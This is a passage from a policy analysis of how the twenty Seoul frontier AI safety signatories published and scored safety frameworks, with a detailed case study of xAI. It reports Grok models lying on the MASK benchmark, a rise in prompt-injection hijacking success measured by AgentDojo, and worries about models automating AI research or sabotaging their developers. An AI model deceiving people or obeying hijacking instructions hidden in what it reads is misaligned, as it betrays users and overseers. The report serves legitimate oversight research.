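Company lawyers may have asked for the phrases "as appropriate" and "how, if at all", or officials may have included them from the start because they guessed what firms would accept. In the second case, the hosts would have traded depth for breadth without any firm raising an objection, and even a complete record of the talks would not show that trade. An early draft, or the names of the companies that declined, would still be better evidence than any comparison with other pledges.

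## Who published a framework, and how much the frameworks commit them to

By December 2025, twelve of the twenty signatories had published a safety framework. A copy of METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* from about March 2025, a month after the deadline, lists eleven: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI and xAI, whose document was still a draft. NVIDIA became the twelfth at around the same time, since METR (2025) included it in a comparison of frameworks that March. METR listed the same twelve in December.

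Ten of the twelve North American signatories have published a framework, compared with only two of the eight from the rest of the world, G42 and Naver. The British government emphasised the signatories' geographical spread in May 2024, but most of the firms that kept their promise to publish are North American.

### The eight that did not

IBM and Samsung published documents of a different kind. IBM pointed to its Principles for Trust and Transparency, its Pillars of Trustworthy AI, its ethics governance framework, and an October 2024 guide to using its Granite models responsibly. METR describes this as a summary of existing practices, not a framework for severe risks. Such a summary has almost no depth, however good the practices are. Samsung published a safety framework for on-device AI, meaning models that run on a phone or other gadget instead of in a data centre. These models have to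 be small, so the framework covers the part of Samsung's work that is probably furthest from the frontier.

METR lists no framework from the other six signatories: Inflection AI, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute, and the three Chinese signatories, Zhipu AI, MiniMax and 01.AI. Its entries date from December 2025, so any of them could have published one since. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which uses evidence up to 3 June 2026, found no framework from Mistral or Zhipu. The institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, ranked Mistral last of nine developers and wrote that Mistral's leaders consistently play down the risks of frontier models. Inflection and the Technology Innovation Institute could perhaps argue that they have no frontier models, and the Seoul definition would make that hard to refute.

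A firm that has published no framework may still have one. Developers can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by signing its Code of Practice, under which they supply their frameworks to the EU's AI Office. According to *Overview of the Code of Practice*, they need to publish only high-level summaries, and only when this helps to reduce risks. Regulators may therefore have read a framework that the public has not seen. A firm in this position would have a policy but would not have met the Seoul commitment to publish it.

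Twelve firms, or 60 percent of the signatories, have published a framework. The figure is 70 percent if IBM and Samsung count. A firm could keep this part of the promise by putting a document on its website, and the commitments left most of the contents to the firm. The publication rate is therefore a poor measure of depth, which depends on what the twelve wrote.

### Three sets of marks

In December 2025, METR checked the twelve frameworks for nine elements: thresholds for dangerous capabilities, protection of model weights, safeguards on release, conditions for halting a release, conditions for halting development, testing that draws out a model's full capabilities, a timetable for tests, accountability, and a procedure for updates. METR marked each element only as present or absent. For several elements it accepted an intention, which makes this the most generous of the three assessments.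 All twelve frameworks have safeguards on release, some form of accountability and a procedure for updates. Only seven address drawing out a model's full capabilities. Without doing so, a developer may conclude that a dangerous model is harmless.

Stelling and colleagues applied a much stricter standard, and the median firm scored 18 percent. They derived 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation, and sorted them into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance. A framework scored 0 percent on a criterion it did not mention and 100 percent on one it handled in an exemplary way. A firm that wrote "we will" scored higher than one that wrote "we may consider". One researcher scored the first three groups, another scored governance, and two more checked the results for consistency.

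The Future of Life Institute asked seven experts to grade companies from A to F in six areas, including safety frameworks. The panel included the computer scientist Stuart Russell and Yi Zeng, who had welcomed the Seoul commitments in 2024. Reviewers could choose how to weight the indicators within each area, and the institute averaged their grades. Only the frameworks grade is relevant here, since the other areas cover matters such as lawsuits over chatbots and military contracts.

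| Framework | METR: elements present, out of 9 | Stelling and colleagues: overall score | Future of Life Institute: frameworks grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9 | 34% | B- |
| OpenAI | 9 | 33% | C+ |
| G42 | 9 | 24% | not graded |
| Meta | 9 | 21% | C- |
| Google DeepMind | 9 | 20% | C |
| Microsoft | 9 | 18% | not graded |
| Amazon | 8 | 18% | not graded |
| xAI | 6 | 16% | D |
| NVIDIA | 5 | 16% | not graded |
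| Magic | 7 | 11% | not graded |
| Naver | 5 | 10% | not graded |
| Cohere | 4 | 8% | not graded |

The raters largely agree on the order. Anthropic comes first or joint first in every column, with OpenAI level or just behind. xAI comes last of the five firms that all three assessed, and Cohere comes last in both assessments that cover it. The raters disagree mainly about Meta and Google DeepMind. Stelling and colleagues put Meta one point ahead because it describes threat scenarios in more detail, while DeepMind relies more on phrases such as "if deemed necessary". AI Lab Watch, a scorecard that also counts safety research and testing, gave DeepMind 20 percent and Meta 5 percent. Meta's framework is therefore about as good as DeepMind's, but its wider safety work is much weaker by AI Lab Watch's measure.

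The raters' agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because they are not independent of one another. Stelling and her co-authors wrote their study at SaferAI, a French non-profit. SaferAI had already released ratings based on 65 criteria in July 2025, according to Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025), so those ratings and the later study amount to one piece of evidence. The Future of Life Institute took its framework indicators and much of the underlying evidence from SaferAI, although its own panel did the grading. METR first proposed such frameworks and helps companies write them.

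The ratings also have different limitations. METR gives the same credit for a firm rule and a loose one, so six frameworks tie at nine. Stelling and colleagues distinguish between the two, but they judged whether a process exists, not how good it is, so a company that sets a precise threshold far too high can still score well. They also judged documents alone, so they may underrate a company with careful staff and a brief policy. The Future of Life Institute graded only five of the twelve published frameworks. It gave Zhipu, which has none, a D-, just below xAI's D, partly because reviewers gave some credit for signing safety commitments. That makes its grades of little use for judging whether signing meant anything.

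The 65 criteria describe an ideal drawn from industries with decades of experience. A firm could do everything the Seoul text asks and still score below half, so the low percentages don't show that firms broke their promises. A different list produces very different scores. In an earlier exercise by the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, fifteen researchers compared companies' policies with the 42 practices in the British government's October 2023 paper, and the best company met 82 percent of them. The comparisons between firms are more informative than the absolute scores.

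These marks also go out of date. Stelling and colleagues scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which the company replaced with a substantially different version 3.0 in February 2026, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy since September 2023. Of the three sets of marks, only the Future of Life Institute's takes account of version 3.0, and Anthropic still came first.

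### What a firm has tied itself to

To hold a firm to its framework, an outsider needs to know what thresholds the firm set, what it must do on reaching them, when it must stop, who else will check its compliance, and whether the rules apply before a model is released. The table covers every published framework except xAI's, in the versions that METR and Stelling et al. examined in 2025.

| Firm | Capability threshold | Safeguards against misuse set out for each threshold | Condition for stopping | Outside review | Threshold for automated AI research |
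|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | In part | Release and development | About yearly, of procedure only | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | In part | Release and development | Of security and safeguards | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | In part | Release and development | Possible, not promised | Yes |
| Meta | Yes | Little or nothing | Release and development | Possible, not promised | No |
| Microsoft | Yes | Little or nothing | Release and development | Not promised | Yes |
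| Amazon | Yes | Little or nothing | Release only | None recorded | Yes |
| G42 | Yes | In part | Release and development | Yearly, of compliance | No |
| Magic | Yes | Little or nothing | Development only | None recorded | Yes |
| NVIDIA | No | Little or nothing | Development only | None recorded | No |
| Naver | No | Little or nothing | Release only | None recorded | No |
| Cohere | No | Little or nothing | None | Security tests only | No |

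Most of the thresholds depend on a word such as "significantly" or "meaningful". Anthropic's policy, for example, had a threshold for a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use a biological or similar weapon. Google DeepMind's is even vaguer, referring to additional expected harm "at severe scale". Two biologists with the same test results could easily disagree about whether a model had reached either threshold. Stelling and colleagues scored eight of the twelve firms at 10 percent or less for numerical thresholds.

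A few firms used numbers in their frameworks. One of Magic's cyber thresholds is a model that makes it at least ten times cheaper for an expert attacker to find unknown flaws or break critical infrastructure. OpenAI's highest threshold for self-improvement includes a model that produces a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months running. Such thresholds are easier to argue about than words like "meaningful", but an outsider would need OpenAI's records to check whether a model had met its threshold. NVIDIA has no capability thresholds. It calculates a risk score by multiplying likelihood, severity and observability, and its own staff supply all three values. The Seoul text permits this because signatories may define their thresholds by estimated risk instead of capability.

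Firms also use different baselines to measure how much a model helps. OpenAI compares what a novice can do with the model to what the same novice could have done with the tools available in 2021, a fixed baseline. Amazon compares its model with whatever research and tools are publicly available, so its baseline rises whenever someone else releases a more capable system. A model that would have crossed Amazon's threshold one year might therefore not cross it the next, even though it would be just as useful to someone making a weapon.

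Some firms define danger by how much a model helps a novice. The natural way to test such a threshold is a human uplift trial, in which some volunteers attempt a task with the model's help and others attempt it without. The Future of Life Institute reported that none of the nine companies in its assessment had run one on the flagship model that the institute assessed. Firms that use these thresholds are therefore mostly estimating the model's help from other tests.

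#### Safeguards that thin out at the top

G42 goes furthest in matching security to danger. For its more dangerous capability levels, it describes protection strong enough that even a state-sponsored group would be very unlikely to steal the model weights. Google DeepMind ties its thresholds to security levels developed by RAND, an American research institute, and explains why it made each match. Amazon devotes nearly three pages to security, including its encryption standards, but lists its safeguards against misuse without saying which ones apply at which level.

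Firms tend to be least specific about their most dangerous models. Anthropic described its safeguards in detail for its second safety level, only in terms of the desired result for the third, and not at all for the fourth. G42 sets out safeguards against misuse for three of its four levels. OpenAI describes its security measures for models at the High level but not at the Critical level. This vagueness is reasonable, since nobody knows exactly how to contain a model that does not exist yet, and a detailed plan could be wrong. But it means outsiders can't judge the plan until the model exists, when the firm has most to lose by waiting.

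No firm scored above 10 percent for setting a measurable standard that its safeguards against misuse must meet. Such a standard might require that fewer than 1 percent of attempts to trick the model into answering a forbidden request succeed. Without one, a firm can call almost any safeguard sufficient.

#### When a firm has to stop

The Seoul promise to stop covers both development and release, but METR found conditions for halting both in the published frameworks of only six of the twenty signatories: Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The frameworks from Amazon and Naver have conditions for halting only release, those from Magic and NVIDIA have them only for development, and Cohere's has them for neither.

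Even among the six, the duty is loose. Stelling and colleagues scored no firm above 50 percent on it. OpenAI says it will halt development at the Critical level until it has adequate safeguards, but it does not say whether it would withdraw a model it had already released. Meta's test is whether a model would "uniquely enable" one of its catastrophic scenarios, so a Meta model might not count if a competitor's model already made the scenario possible.

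Anthropic and OpenAI included similar clauses. Anthropic's version 2.2 allowed it to lower its safeguards if another developer had released an equally dangerous model without them, on the grounds that Anthropic would then be adding little risk. This makes sense for a single firm, because stopping alone achieves less when a rival carries on. But if every firm has such a clause, the least careful developer can loosen everyone's duty, even if that developer never signed the commitments. The Seoul commitments contain no exception for competitors' actions. By mid-2026, four of the leading firms had further weakened their pledges to pause, according to the Future of Life Institute's reviewers.

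In models of self-enforcing agreements, the threat that others will stop cooperating deters members from breaking the agreement. A competitor clause could deter rivals in the same way if they feared losing the firm's restraint. Rivals in this market have less reason to fear that, because a firm that releases a dangerous model also gains customers from the one that holds back.

#### Who else looks

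G42 promised annual external audits of its compliance. Anthropic promised a third-party review about once a year of whether it had followed its procedures, but not of whether they worked. The current edition of its policy, in force since 8 July 2026, has a section on how it selects outside reviewers for its risk reports and what access they get. OpenAI requires independent checks of its security, and will have outsiders test its other safeguards if it thinks this is necessary and good enough testers are available.

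Microsoft places its framework within the company's general internal audit, while seven of the twelve firms do not mention internal audit. None of the twelve promised to let outside evaluators write up their findings without interference, and the Future of Life Institute noted that OpenAI and Google DeepMind pay some of their external testers. A paid tester can still be honest, but readers cannot tell whether the company could have stopped an unfavourable report. All of this is compatible with the Seoul text, under which firms only had to explain how, if at all, outsiders were involved.

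#### Models that only the staff can use

A developer's own researchers use a new model before customers do, and the main danger at that stage is that it speeds up or takes over the work of building its successors. Six of the eleven firms in the table have a threshold for this. Anthropic's first threshold was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher. One of Google DeepMind's thresholds is the ability to automate the work of any team of Google researchers improving AI, at about the same cost as the team. Meta considers automated research only as something that could worsen its cyber and biological risks.

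Outsiders are also least able to check these thresholds. Anyone with access to a released model can test whether it writes malicious software, but only the company knows how much of its research the model is doing.

OpenAI's coverage of internal use depends on the model's level, since a model at the High level needs only security controls until the company is ready to release it. OpenAI was also the only company that told the Future of Life Institute how its outside testing relates to internal use. It disclosed that outside testers had finished only after a period of broad use within the company. The reviewers credited Google DeepMind with adding internal use to its framework. California's SB 53 now requires large developers to cover internal use, so later frameworks should address it in more detail.

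### OpenAI and Cohere on the same model

The difference between a strong framework and a weak one is easiest to see in a single case. Suppose OpenAI and Cohere each train a model that can break into a reasonably well-defended network from start to finish without human help. The table shows how each company's framework, as of late 2025, would apply to its model.

| | OpenAI | Cohere |
|---|---|---|
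| Has the model crossed a line that the firm drew in advance? | Yes, the High level for cybersecurity | No. Cohere lists malware among the harms it considers, and rates harms from low to very high |
| What must happen before release? | Safeguards must reduce the risk of severe harm sufficiently | Cohere applies general measures, such as refusing harmful requests and monitoring outputs |
| Who decides? | OpenAI's leadership, usually with advice from its Safety Advisory Group. A board committee oversees the process, and the board can reverse decisions | The chief scientist, with authority from the chief executive |
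| When must development stop? | At the next level, Critical, until safeguards are ready | No condition stated |
| What do outsiders check? | Security, and other safeguards if OpenAI thinks it necessary | Outside testers try to break into its systems and misuse its models |

OpenAI's document has weaknesses. "Reasonably" well defended and "sufficiently" reduced are matters of opinion, and the company's leaders can decide without the advisory group. Even so, OpenAI must judge whether the model is at the High level, and anyone who disagrees can cite the definition. When OpenAI declared in September 2026 that Astra had reached the Critical level, outsiders knew what that meant because the company had defined the level in advance. If a Cohere model acquired the same abilities, Cohere's framework would not require the company to announce it or to do anything it was not already doing.

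Cohere's framework rates how likely and how severe different harms are, and Stelling and colleagues gave it the highest mark of any firm for prioritizing risks. Cohere sells its models to businesses, and it chose harms that a business customer might plausibly encounter, such as insecure code or illegally discriminatory decisions. Unlike most firms, it explained its exclusions, arguing that it left out nuclear weapons and self-replicating models because research on such dangers is still immature.

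Cohere's framework has little to do with the catastrophes that the other frameworks address. It is hard to call this a breach of the commitments, because the signatories never defined "severe risks" and the framework roughly follows the priorities that Cohere's chief executive had set out in May 2024. If the commitments had defined severe risks as mass-casualty weapons and large cyberattacks, Cohere would have had to write a different framework or decline to sign.

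### How much of this the pledge produced

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had frameworks when the Seoul commitments were announced, so the pledge cannot have caused them, though the approaching summit may have hurried DeepMind. Anthropic claims some credit for the other two frameworks, noting that both companies adopted broadly similar ones within months of its own. Anthropic has an interest in saying so, but the dates are consistent with its claim.

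The deadline is more likely to have prompted the other nine. METR's first comparison, in August 2024, covered three frameworks. The March 2025 edition covered twelve, and the deadline fell in the seven months between them. METR's December 2025 list contains no new names. If companies had been publishing for their own reasons, the dates would probably have been more spread out. The pattern suggests that the deadline prompted firms to publish, and that the pressure on the rest faded once it had passed.

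The Seoul pledge influenced some of the nine companies more than others. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon had made related promises to the White House, and European rules were on the way, so they would probably have published some version of their frameworks anyway. Magic is harder to judge because the public did not learn that it had signed until 7 February 2025. It may have agreed privately and then written its policy for the pledge, or it may have already had a policy and signed because doing so required no extra work. NVIDIA joined the list on the same day and published its framework within weeks, which suggests more clearly that the pledge prompted it. There is also a strong case that the pledge prompted the frameworks from Cohere, G42 and Naver, which faced less pressure from elsewhere.

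In the scoring by Stelling and colleagues, the three early firms (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind) average 29 percent, and the eight later firms other than xAI average 16 percent. The gap suggests that firms that wrote for the deadline committed to less. But the early three had all revised their frameworks by the time of the scoring, so the scores don't cleanly measure what each group would have written without the Seoul commitments. Google DeepMind, at 20 percent, is closer to the later group than to Anthropic and OpenAI.

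The frameworks that the pledge most plausibly produced are among the thinnest. Naver scored 10 percent and Cohere 8 percent. A firm with no framework would score zero, so the pledge moved these firms only a short way on paper. They might have published nothing without the pledge, but readers learn little from their frameworks about what they would do with a dangerous model.

G42 is the exception, because it had no framework before Seoul but its document ranked third, ahead of Google DeepMind's. It is the only firm with a full management committee for these risks, and it makes the strongest promise of outside audits. Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI helped write the framework, so the raters were partly marking their own organisation's work. The score may be high partly because the text matches the criteria unusually well. However, METR separately checked for nine elements and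 found all of them in G42's framework and in those of only five other firms.

If the help did make the difference, it worked like the assistance that attracted more members to some environmental treaties. A firm that is new to this work may lack the specialists to write a good framework, even if it wants one. Other firms could also get help, since METR has published an example framework for developers behind the frontier and offers to advise firms that are considering one. The difficulty of drafting is therefore a poor excuse for the firms that published nothing.

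The later firms could also have borrowed from one another. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a firm that copied the best-scoring provision on each criterion would score 54 percent, three times the median, and some of those provisions come from firms with low overall scores. Naver gives the final decision on a model to its board or the board's risk committee, and NVIDIA promises regular safety drills. The gap between the best provisions and the typical framework is widest in governance, where they score 75 percent and 20 percent. Appointing a risk officer or hiring an auditor required no new science, though firms can fairly blame immature science for their vague thresholds.

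## xAI: a framework published as a draft and then replaced

The twelfth framework is xAI's, and the company has published four rather different versions of it. Elon Musk founded xAI little more than a year before it signed in Seoul. The company had not joined the White House commitments and was not among the three signatories that already had a detailed safety policy. Its main product is Grok, a family of language models that also answers users on X, Musk's social network.

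### Four versions

In its *Risk Management Framework (Draft)*, xAI (2025) promised an updated version within three months. The draft is dated 10 February 2025, the day the Paris summit opened, so the update was due by 10 May. On 13 May, Wiggers (2025) reported in *xAI's promised safety report is MIA* that the watchdog group The Midas Project had noticed xAI missing the deadline. xAI published the final version on 20 August, about three months late. Another copy of the draft is dated 20 February, but xAI was late even counting from then. Wiggers and Dataconomy's *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline* (2025) both mistakenly place the February summit in Seoul instead of Paris.

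xAI revised this text on 30 December 2025, renaming it the Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework, and replaced it with a largely new one on 30 June 2026.

| | Draft, February 2025 | August 2025 | December 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Future models not yet in development | xAI's models, including Grok | Same | xAI's frontier models |
| Main risks | Malicious use, loss of control | Same | Same | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation |
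| Size of a catastrophe | Over 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage | Same | Over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | No figure |
| Numerical limits | Blanks, with examples | Two | The same two | None |
| Can benefits justify releasing a model that exceeds a limit? | Conceivably | Conceivably | Conceivably | No such clause |
| Shutting down a system that makes a catastrophe more likely | xAI "would" | xAI "may" | xAI "may" | xAI "may" |

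Going by xAI's training dates, the draft never applied to the release of any model listed in the training-data disclosure attached to the December version. In that disclosure, xAI (2025) dates the start of training for both Grok 3 and Grok 4 to about September 2024, five months before the draft. The first listed model to start training later was Grok 4.1, in about May 2025, and the August version had replaced the draft by the time xAI released it.

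Between February and August, xAI also weakened several promises. In February it said it "would immediately notify" law enforcement of an imminent threat, but by August it said only that it "may" do so if it decides this is warranted. The June 2026 version restores a firm promise to report, but only for incidents that the law requires xAI to report. The February draft allowed Grok to answer dangerous requests only from vetted users such as safety auditors. In August xAI added large business customers under contract and anyone asking for information that is easy to find online. The exception for easily found information is sensible, since withholding it protects nobody, but it will cover more as more capable models and tools become publicly available.

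### From six capability limits to two other numbers

In the draft, xAI planned to treat its safeguards as adequate only if Grok scored within certain limits on benchmarks, or standard tests, of dangerous knowledge and skills. It wrote most of the limits as "X%" and put a strict example beside each. The table shows five of the six example limits beside the draft's comparison scores. The last column shows Grok 4's scores without safeguards, from xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025). A model card, or system card, is a developer's report on a model's test results and safeguards.

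| Test | Example limit | Comparison in the draft | Grok 4 without safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test, on laboratory problems | 15% | Expert virologists, 22.1% | 60% |
| BioLP-bench, on finding mistakes in biology procedures | 20% | Experts, 38.4% | 47% |
| WMDP, biology questions | 65% | GPT-4, 82.2% | 87% |
| WMDP, cybersecurity questions | 50% | GPT-4, 55.3% | 79% |
| Cybench, hacking exercises | 30% | Best model in 2024, 35% | 43% |

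These scores don't show a breach, because xAI never adopted the limits and had intended them to apply with safeguards switched on. But meeting the first limit would have meant making the public version of Grok worse at virology problems than the average specialist. Few developers would accept that, and it would have made Grok less useful to doctors and students as well as to terrorists.

In August xAI (2025) dropped all six limits on dangerous capabilities and set two others. Grok must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted requests in an internal biology and chemistry test that xAI built with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. It must also lie on fewer than half the questions in MASK, which compares what a model says under pressure to lie with what it says when asked neutrally. The MASK figure was one of the draft's examples. xAI said it planned to add more thresholds, and repeated the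 sentence in December without adding any.

Testing whether Grok refuses dangerous requests is a more direct check on misuse than capping its general knowledge, so the first limit is a reasonable replacement. It's also more precise than the wording in most other frameworks. But 1 in 20 is a loose standard for help with a biological weapon. If each attempt had an independent 5 percent chance of getting through, a user who tried twenty times would have a 64 percent chance of getting at least one answer. Outsiders also need a result to compare with the limit. xAI published the Grok 4 card on the same day and reported in it that Grok answered almost none of a broad set of criminal requests, but gave no separate figure for the biology and chemistry test.

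A bigger problem with the MASK limit is that it has little to do with the danger it is supposed to measure. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, an essay from the scorecard AI Lab Watch, argues that xAI was not thinking seriously about catastrophic risks and that MASK "has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment". A model could tell the truth on this test and still sabotage its developer's work, or lie often and be too weak to do any damage. About a week later, the essay's author wrote that xAI had not replied.

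### The Seoul promises

xAI's draft did not keep the promise in paragraph II to set and explain thresholds, because the thresholds were blank. The August and December versions kept it in part. The Seoul text lets a firm define thresholds by its safeguards, so a refusal rate is acceptable, and xAI described in detail the steps towards a biological weapon with which Grok must not help. But xAI did not explain why it chose 1 in 20 or one half. It set no limit at all for cyberattacks, on the grounds that outside testers had found its models less capable than a human professional.

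xAI called its two numbers criteria for deployment, so under the promise to stop in paragraph IV, exceeding one should have blocked a release. It also said that the benefits might conceivably outweigh the risk on a particular benchmark, which leaves the decision open. Neither version had a condition for halting development.

In the June 2026 version, xAI (2026) said for the first time that it will continue to develop, sell or use a model only if it judges the model's risks acceptable. This comes much closer to paragraph IV. However, the version refers to risk tiers and thresholds without giving numerical limits or stating where any of them lie. The Seoul promise needs both numerical limits and a firm duty to stop, and the 2025 version had only the limits.

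No version of the framework names the person or committee that decides on a release. The draft mentions "risk owners" for weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. In December xAI made them responsible for periodically auditing how well staff carry out the framework, so the people in charge of reducing a risk also check their own work.

The three outside ratings fit this reading, since xAI's framework came last among the five frameworks that all three covered. The ratings predate the June 2026 version. Its new condition for continuing development could raise xAI's marks, but dropping the numbers could lower them.

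### What xAI did when it released models

xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a system card. According to Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*, the company said it had carried out internal evaluations. Critics had already complained that other leading developers published their reports late, but xAI appeared to have skipped the step altogether. Boaz Barak of OpenAI and Samuel Marks of Anthropic were among the researchers at rival firms who criticised xAI in public. Both worked for competitors, though their own employers did publish such reports.

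xAI published the Grok 4 model card about six weeks after releasing the model. It said there that Grok 4's biology skills were well above those of human experts, that it had installed filters against requests about biological and chemical weapons, and that it considered the overall risk low. People worried about biological weapons would have wanted this information at release.

| Model | Public release | Date of card | Rate of lying on MASK |
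|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | 20 August 2025 | 43% |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | Late August 2025 | 26 August 2025 | 71.9% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 19 September 2025 | 19 September 2025 | 47%, or 63% with reasoning turned off |
| Grok 4.20 | By 2 March 2026, as a beta | 7 April 2026 | 27%, on a modified version |
| Grok 4.5 | 8 July 2026 | 14 July 2026 | 0.67%, with changed grading |

Grok Code Fast 1 was the first test of the new limits, and it failed one of them within a week. It is a programming model that, according to xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025), can call tools and work through a user's project. Its dishonesty rate on MASK was 71.9 percent, and xAI released it anyway. The Information reported that the company had broken its safety policy.

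xAI defended the release in the card without mentioning a breach. It argued that the model was weaker than Grok 4 in dangerous skills, and that few people would use a coding tool as a general assistant, so the MASK results raised no serious concern for now. The first argument is fair, because a weak model can do less harm whether it lies or not. The second is much less convincing. A coding agent runs commands on real computers, often with little supervision, and xAI had adopted the MASK limit to guard against loss of control. A developer worried about that danger should care more about honesty in a coding agent than in a chatbot.

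xAI could have cited its clause on benefits outweighing risks, which would have made the release consistent with the framework. Either way, the limit did not stop xAI from releasing the model.

Grok 4 Fast exceeded the same limit in one of its two modes. According to xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), the model can respond faster by skipping reasoning, the step in which it works through a problem before answering. Microsoft's product page, *Grok 4 Fast Reasoning*, lists a lying rate of 47 percent with reasoning and 63 percent without. Microsoft recommends turning reasoning on and instructing the model to be honest. This helps customers who follow the advice, but the product included the mode that exceeded the limit.

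The later figures look far better, although much of the improvement may come from changes to the test. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reports 27 percent on a modified version of MASK. In SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026), the company stopped counting answers in which the model is obviously playing a role, and the rate fell to 0.67 percent. The change is defensible, because a model asked to play a liar isn't deceiving anyone. But xAI also wrote that it now tracks MASK as "a release indicator rather than a pass/fail result". It had removed the 50 percent limit from its framework two weeks earlier. (The company has traded as SpaceXAI since SpaceX bought it in February 2026, an acquisition reported by Park (2026), in *SpaceXAI Ships Grok 4.5 at $2/$6*.)

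xAI's limit on lying also did not cover hijacking, which xAI measured separately with AgentDojo. That test measures whether an attacker can hijack a model by hiding instructions in the material it reads. Attacks succeeded 2 percent of the time against Grok 4 and 33 percent against Grok 4.20. xAI may have set up the two tests differently, but it had no threshold for hijacking that could have forced it to explain the increase. It concluded that Grok 4.20 posed no significantly greater risk than earlier models.

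xAI's reporting has improved in other ways. On its *Trust & Safety* page, the company says it publishes detailed cards for each of its frontier models. It dated xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) and SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) to the day it released each model, although five days after publishing the Grok 4.6 card it had to correct several results, including the one for MASK. For Grok 4.20, it gave outside evaluators an early version to test for misuse and deception, without naming them.

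The timing of the cards has been uneven, though. Miller (2026), in *Musk, xAI tout newest Grok update as only 'non-woke' platform*, shows users already trying a beta of Grok 4.20 five weeks before its card, and Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported the launch of Grok 4.5 six days before the card's date. In the Grok 4.5 card, xAI describes the model's knowledge of biology and chemistry as "sub-threshold" but states no threshold. The model scored 65.5 percent on the virology test, about three times the expert average, so readers have good reason to ask where the threshold is. xAI reported that the model refused about 98 percent of dangerous biology requests and 97 percent of chemistry ones. Those rates would have satisfied the old limit of 1 in 20, though the test may have changed.

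Common Sense Media, which reviews technology for families, rated Grok's overall risk "Unacceptable" in its *AI Risk Assessment* (2026), citing serious safety failures, poor age checks and failing content moderation. The Seoul commitments mostly cover different dangers, so the rating is weak evidence about biological weapons or loss of control. It does suggest that xAI struggled with safeguards that are easier to test.

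### What the pledge changed

The draft's publication date is the strongest evidence that the pledge mattered. xAI published it on the day of the Seoul deadline, with the thresholds left blank and a note that its plans for loss of control were not yet fully developed. A company publishing on its own schedule would probably have waited until it could fill in the thresholds. No law yet required a framework. The EU's duties for developers of general-purpose models began in August 2025, and California's law on frontier developers took effect in January 2026.

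xAI might have written a framework even without a summit. Its safety adviser, Dan Hendrycks, co-authored both MASK and the virology test, and if he wanted firms to use them, he might have persuaded xAI to write one. But his influence wouldn't explain why the company published an unfinished text on that particular day.

Seoul had less influence on the later versions. The August version appeared about five weeks after the criticism of Grok 4 and less than three weeks after the EU duties began, and xAI noted in the Grok 4 card that the model was available to customers in the EU. The pledge, the press and the EU could each have prompted it, and the dates don't show which of them did. The other two versions are easier to explain. xAI states in the December version that it complies with the California law, and it took its new definition of catastrophe from that law. It based much of the June 2026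 version on the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, including the four kinds of risk. None of the four versions mentions the Seoul commitments.

This suggests that the commitment was shallow and that xAI kept it late. xAI had a text to show in Paris, but it published thresholds, the most demanding part of the promise to publish, six months later, and it chose them itself. The release of Grok Code Fast 1 is better evidence that xAI's threshold was weak than that the Seoul text was strong. Paragraph IV forbids a release above a threshold, so xAI arguably broke a deeper promise. But a 50 percent rate of lying on a benchmark is a poor measure of intolerable danger, and xAI had written itself an exception.

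The idea that a first step led to more has some support. xAI now assesses more kinds of risk, promises to stop if it finds them unacceptable, and says its security must resist state-sponsored thieves. But it made most of these changes in the version written around the EU code. Already having a framework probably made the changes easier, but California's law would have required xAI to publish one by January 2026 anyway. The pledge therefore brought publication forward by less than eleven months, and for the first six of those months xAI had only a draft that covered none of the models it was selling.

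## Zhipu and the other Chinese signatories

Three Chinese firms signed the Seoul commitments, and none appears to have published a safety framework. Zhipu AI was among the first sixteen signatories in May 2024, and MiniMax and 01.AI joined in February 2025. Their failure to publish matters because observers in 2024 counted Chinese participation among the summit's main achievements.

### The only Chinese firm among the first sixteen

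Zhipu grew out of a research group at Tsinghua University, according to the Beijing municipal government's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Achieves Major Breakthrough* (2026). Singer ranked it third by market share among Chinese firms selling language models to businesses, but the South China Morning Post featured its signature in the headline *China's Zhipu AI joins 15 tech firms including Google, Microsoft*.

The signature stood out because the Chinese government had not joined the ministers' statement. Freshfields observed that only a group of Western-allied democracies joined most of the summit's statements. The law firm thought it "particularly significant" that both Chinese and American companies had signed the commitments, since the two countries have strong AI industries and regulate technology differently. Silicon UK's *AI Safety Summit 2024* (2024) reported Sunak's claim that the commitments set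 "a precedent for global standards on AI safety", which he could hardly have made if every signatory had come from an allied country.

Singer was less satisfied and saw the absence of other Chinese firms as a serious limitation. Two weeks before the Paris summit, he hoped more of them would sign there and publish frameworks alongside their Western counterparts. MLex reported within days that MiniMax and 01.AI were on the list of signatories, but neither company published a framework.

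### What the three firms have published

METR listed no framework from Zhipu, MiniMax or 01.AI either just after the deadline or in December 2025. It counted twelve published frameworks in its comparison, all from firms outside China. These lists are the main evidence on MiniMax and 01.AI, but METR could have missed a document that a firm published only in Chinese.

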